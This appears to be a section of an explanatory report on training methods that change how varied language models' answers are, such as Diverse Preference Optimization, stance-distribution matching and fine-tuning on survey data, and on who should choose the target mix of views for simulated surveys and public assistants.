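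Slocum and colleagues tested their method on a small Mistral model, pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six. It changes the probability of whole answers instead of single words, so its output never became mostly nonsense. But quality still declined as diversity increased, and the best results came from settings well short of w = 1. Ordinary preference tuning did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, while the more diverse model solved more of the hardest problems when it had many attempts.

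Matching the raters' split is also different from matching public opinion. Raters choose the answer they would like an assistant to give, so a rater who resents immigrants may still prefer a polite answer. Even with w at 1, the model would reproduce the raters' preferences for answers, which may be kinder than their opinions.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training examples instead of the formula. The method has a model write many answers to each prompt, scores them for quality, and pairs the rarest good answer with the most common poor one. Ordinary tuning then teaches the model to prefer the first to the second.

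In one test, the researchers asked for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Llama 3.1 8B called more than a tenth of them Astrid. On average across the three details, 54.1 per cent of the values were distinct after the new training, compared with 8.5 per cent after standard preference tuning of the same kind. The paper calls this difference of 45.6 percentage points a 45.6 per cent improvement, which greatly understates it. When the researchers asked for five words to use in a story, diversity was 74.6 per cent higher than with standard tuning, but quality was 6.4 per cent lower.

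Lanchantin and colleagues' method aims to give all good answers similar probabilities, not to match how often people give them, and real jobs and opinions are not equally common. A hostile opinion might not return at all, since a reward model that scores it poorly would exclude it from the good answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data, describes related methods that give unusual answers extra weight or reward novelty and surprise. More novelty is useful in fiction, but in answers to an opinion poll it could make rare opinions too common.

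Of these training methods, only stance-distribution matching lets a developer specify the mix of perspectives a model should express. Dierking and colleagues train the model as usual, to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model, but add a penalty when its mix of perspectives departs from a chosen target. In theory, this changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, the best are still favored as much as they would be under ordinary tuning.

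The strength of the penalty determines the result. If ordinary tuning gives perspective s a share p(s) and the target is q(s), the new share is proportional to

p(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a

where a runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (an exact match). Suppose that ordinary tuning produces 92 per cent warm answers and 8 per cent critical ones, and the target is 60/40. At a = 0.5, the result is 81/19.

One language model decides which prompts the target applies to, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing views. Dierking and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3 model in two settings, in an evaluation they call preliminary. In both settings, training moved the model towards the rewarded side of one cultural difference and brought its answers on another closer to the chosen mix. The target applies to all the relevant prompts together, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take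 too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always giving one view on some questions and the opposite view on others, and a researcher who asked a single question repeatedly would then get uniform answers.

### When a model is too varied

Methods that only increase variety assume that the model has too little. That is usually true of answers about people, but Skobelev and colleagues showed in September 2026 that models can also have too much. They measured the chance that two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's chance by the human one. If a town's answers split 60/40 and a model's split 95/5, the chances are 52 and 90.5 per cent, so the ratio is 1.74. A ratio below 1 means that the model varies more than people do.

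Researchers fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large surveys, with each respondent's demographic group in the prompt. Before this training, three models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1, the value at which a model's answers are as varied as people's. The clearest cases of excessive variety came from computer programs, which were compared by similarity of structure instead of exact matches. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human data moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

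On the surveys, all four models came within 10 per cent of the human level after about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question. With fewer examples, the model that had started close to the human level became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. NORC had needed only 100 answers to change the length and tone of GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing, but getting the proportions right seems to take many more.

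Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and model distributions. Fine-tuning that brings the whole distribution close to the human one therefore brings the amount of variety close too. But matching the amount of variety doesn't guarantee that the distributions match. A model that is hostile 60 per cent of the time has a ratio of exactly 1 in a town that is 60 per cent favourable. The ratio also treats each question separately, so it doesn't measure whether individual simulated people hold realistic combinations of views.

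Fine-tuning is the most direct way to pass the stricter test because it trains the model on the distribution of human answers, but it requires the data that simulation was supposed to replace. It saves money only if a model trained on some questions also does better on others. Skobelev and colleagues cite some evidence of this from Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model on 1,000 survey records and made its answers to other surveys more realistic overall. Those answers may still be wrong for particular social groups.

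### Who chooses the target

For a simulated survey, the target is a matter of fact. The researcher must decide which population the answers should represent and at what date, and then needs some human answers from that population to calibrate the model and others to check it. It is best to make these choices before seeing the simulated results, because otherwise it would be easy to adjust α or the persona's wording until the model gives the expected answer.

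A faithful simulation of human writing would have to include unpleasant text, such as the dehumanising language that Zhang, Xu and Alvero found in people's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that asking models for several answers with probabilities did not make them less safe. That is reassuring for an assistant, but if safety training is part of why hostile opinions are missing, a method that leaves it intact may not restore them. A research team could keep a fine-tuned model for its own use and leave the public assistant unchanged.

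A survey cannot determine which views a public assistant should express, or how often. If 40 per cent of a town is hostile to immigrants, it does not follow that the assistant should be hostile in 40 per cent of its replies. It could describe the range of opinion in every reply, or give each serious position equal space. On a factual question, it should give the right answer however many people believe the wrong one. These options have different consequences for the people described and the people asking, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

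At present, developers choose the target mix of views. Dierking and colleagues don't say how it should be chosen, and their method would work equally well for a developer who wanted to promote one side. But developers who set no target are also choosing, because the mix they get from ordinary preference tuning depends on which raters they hired and how strongly they trained the model. A stated target would at least let outsiders see the choice and object to it. The people whose views and lives the model describes have a strong claim to be consulted, especially those in small groups, whose opinions barely affect an average.
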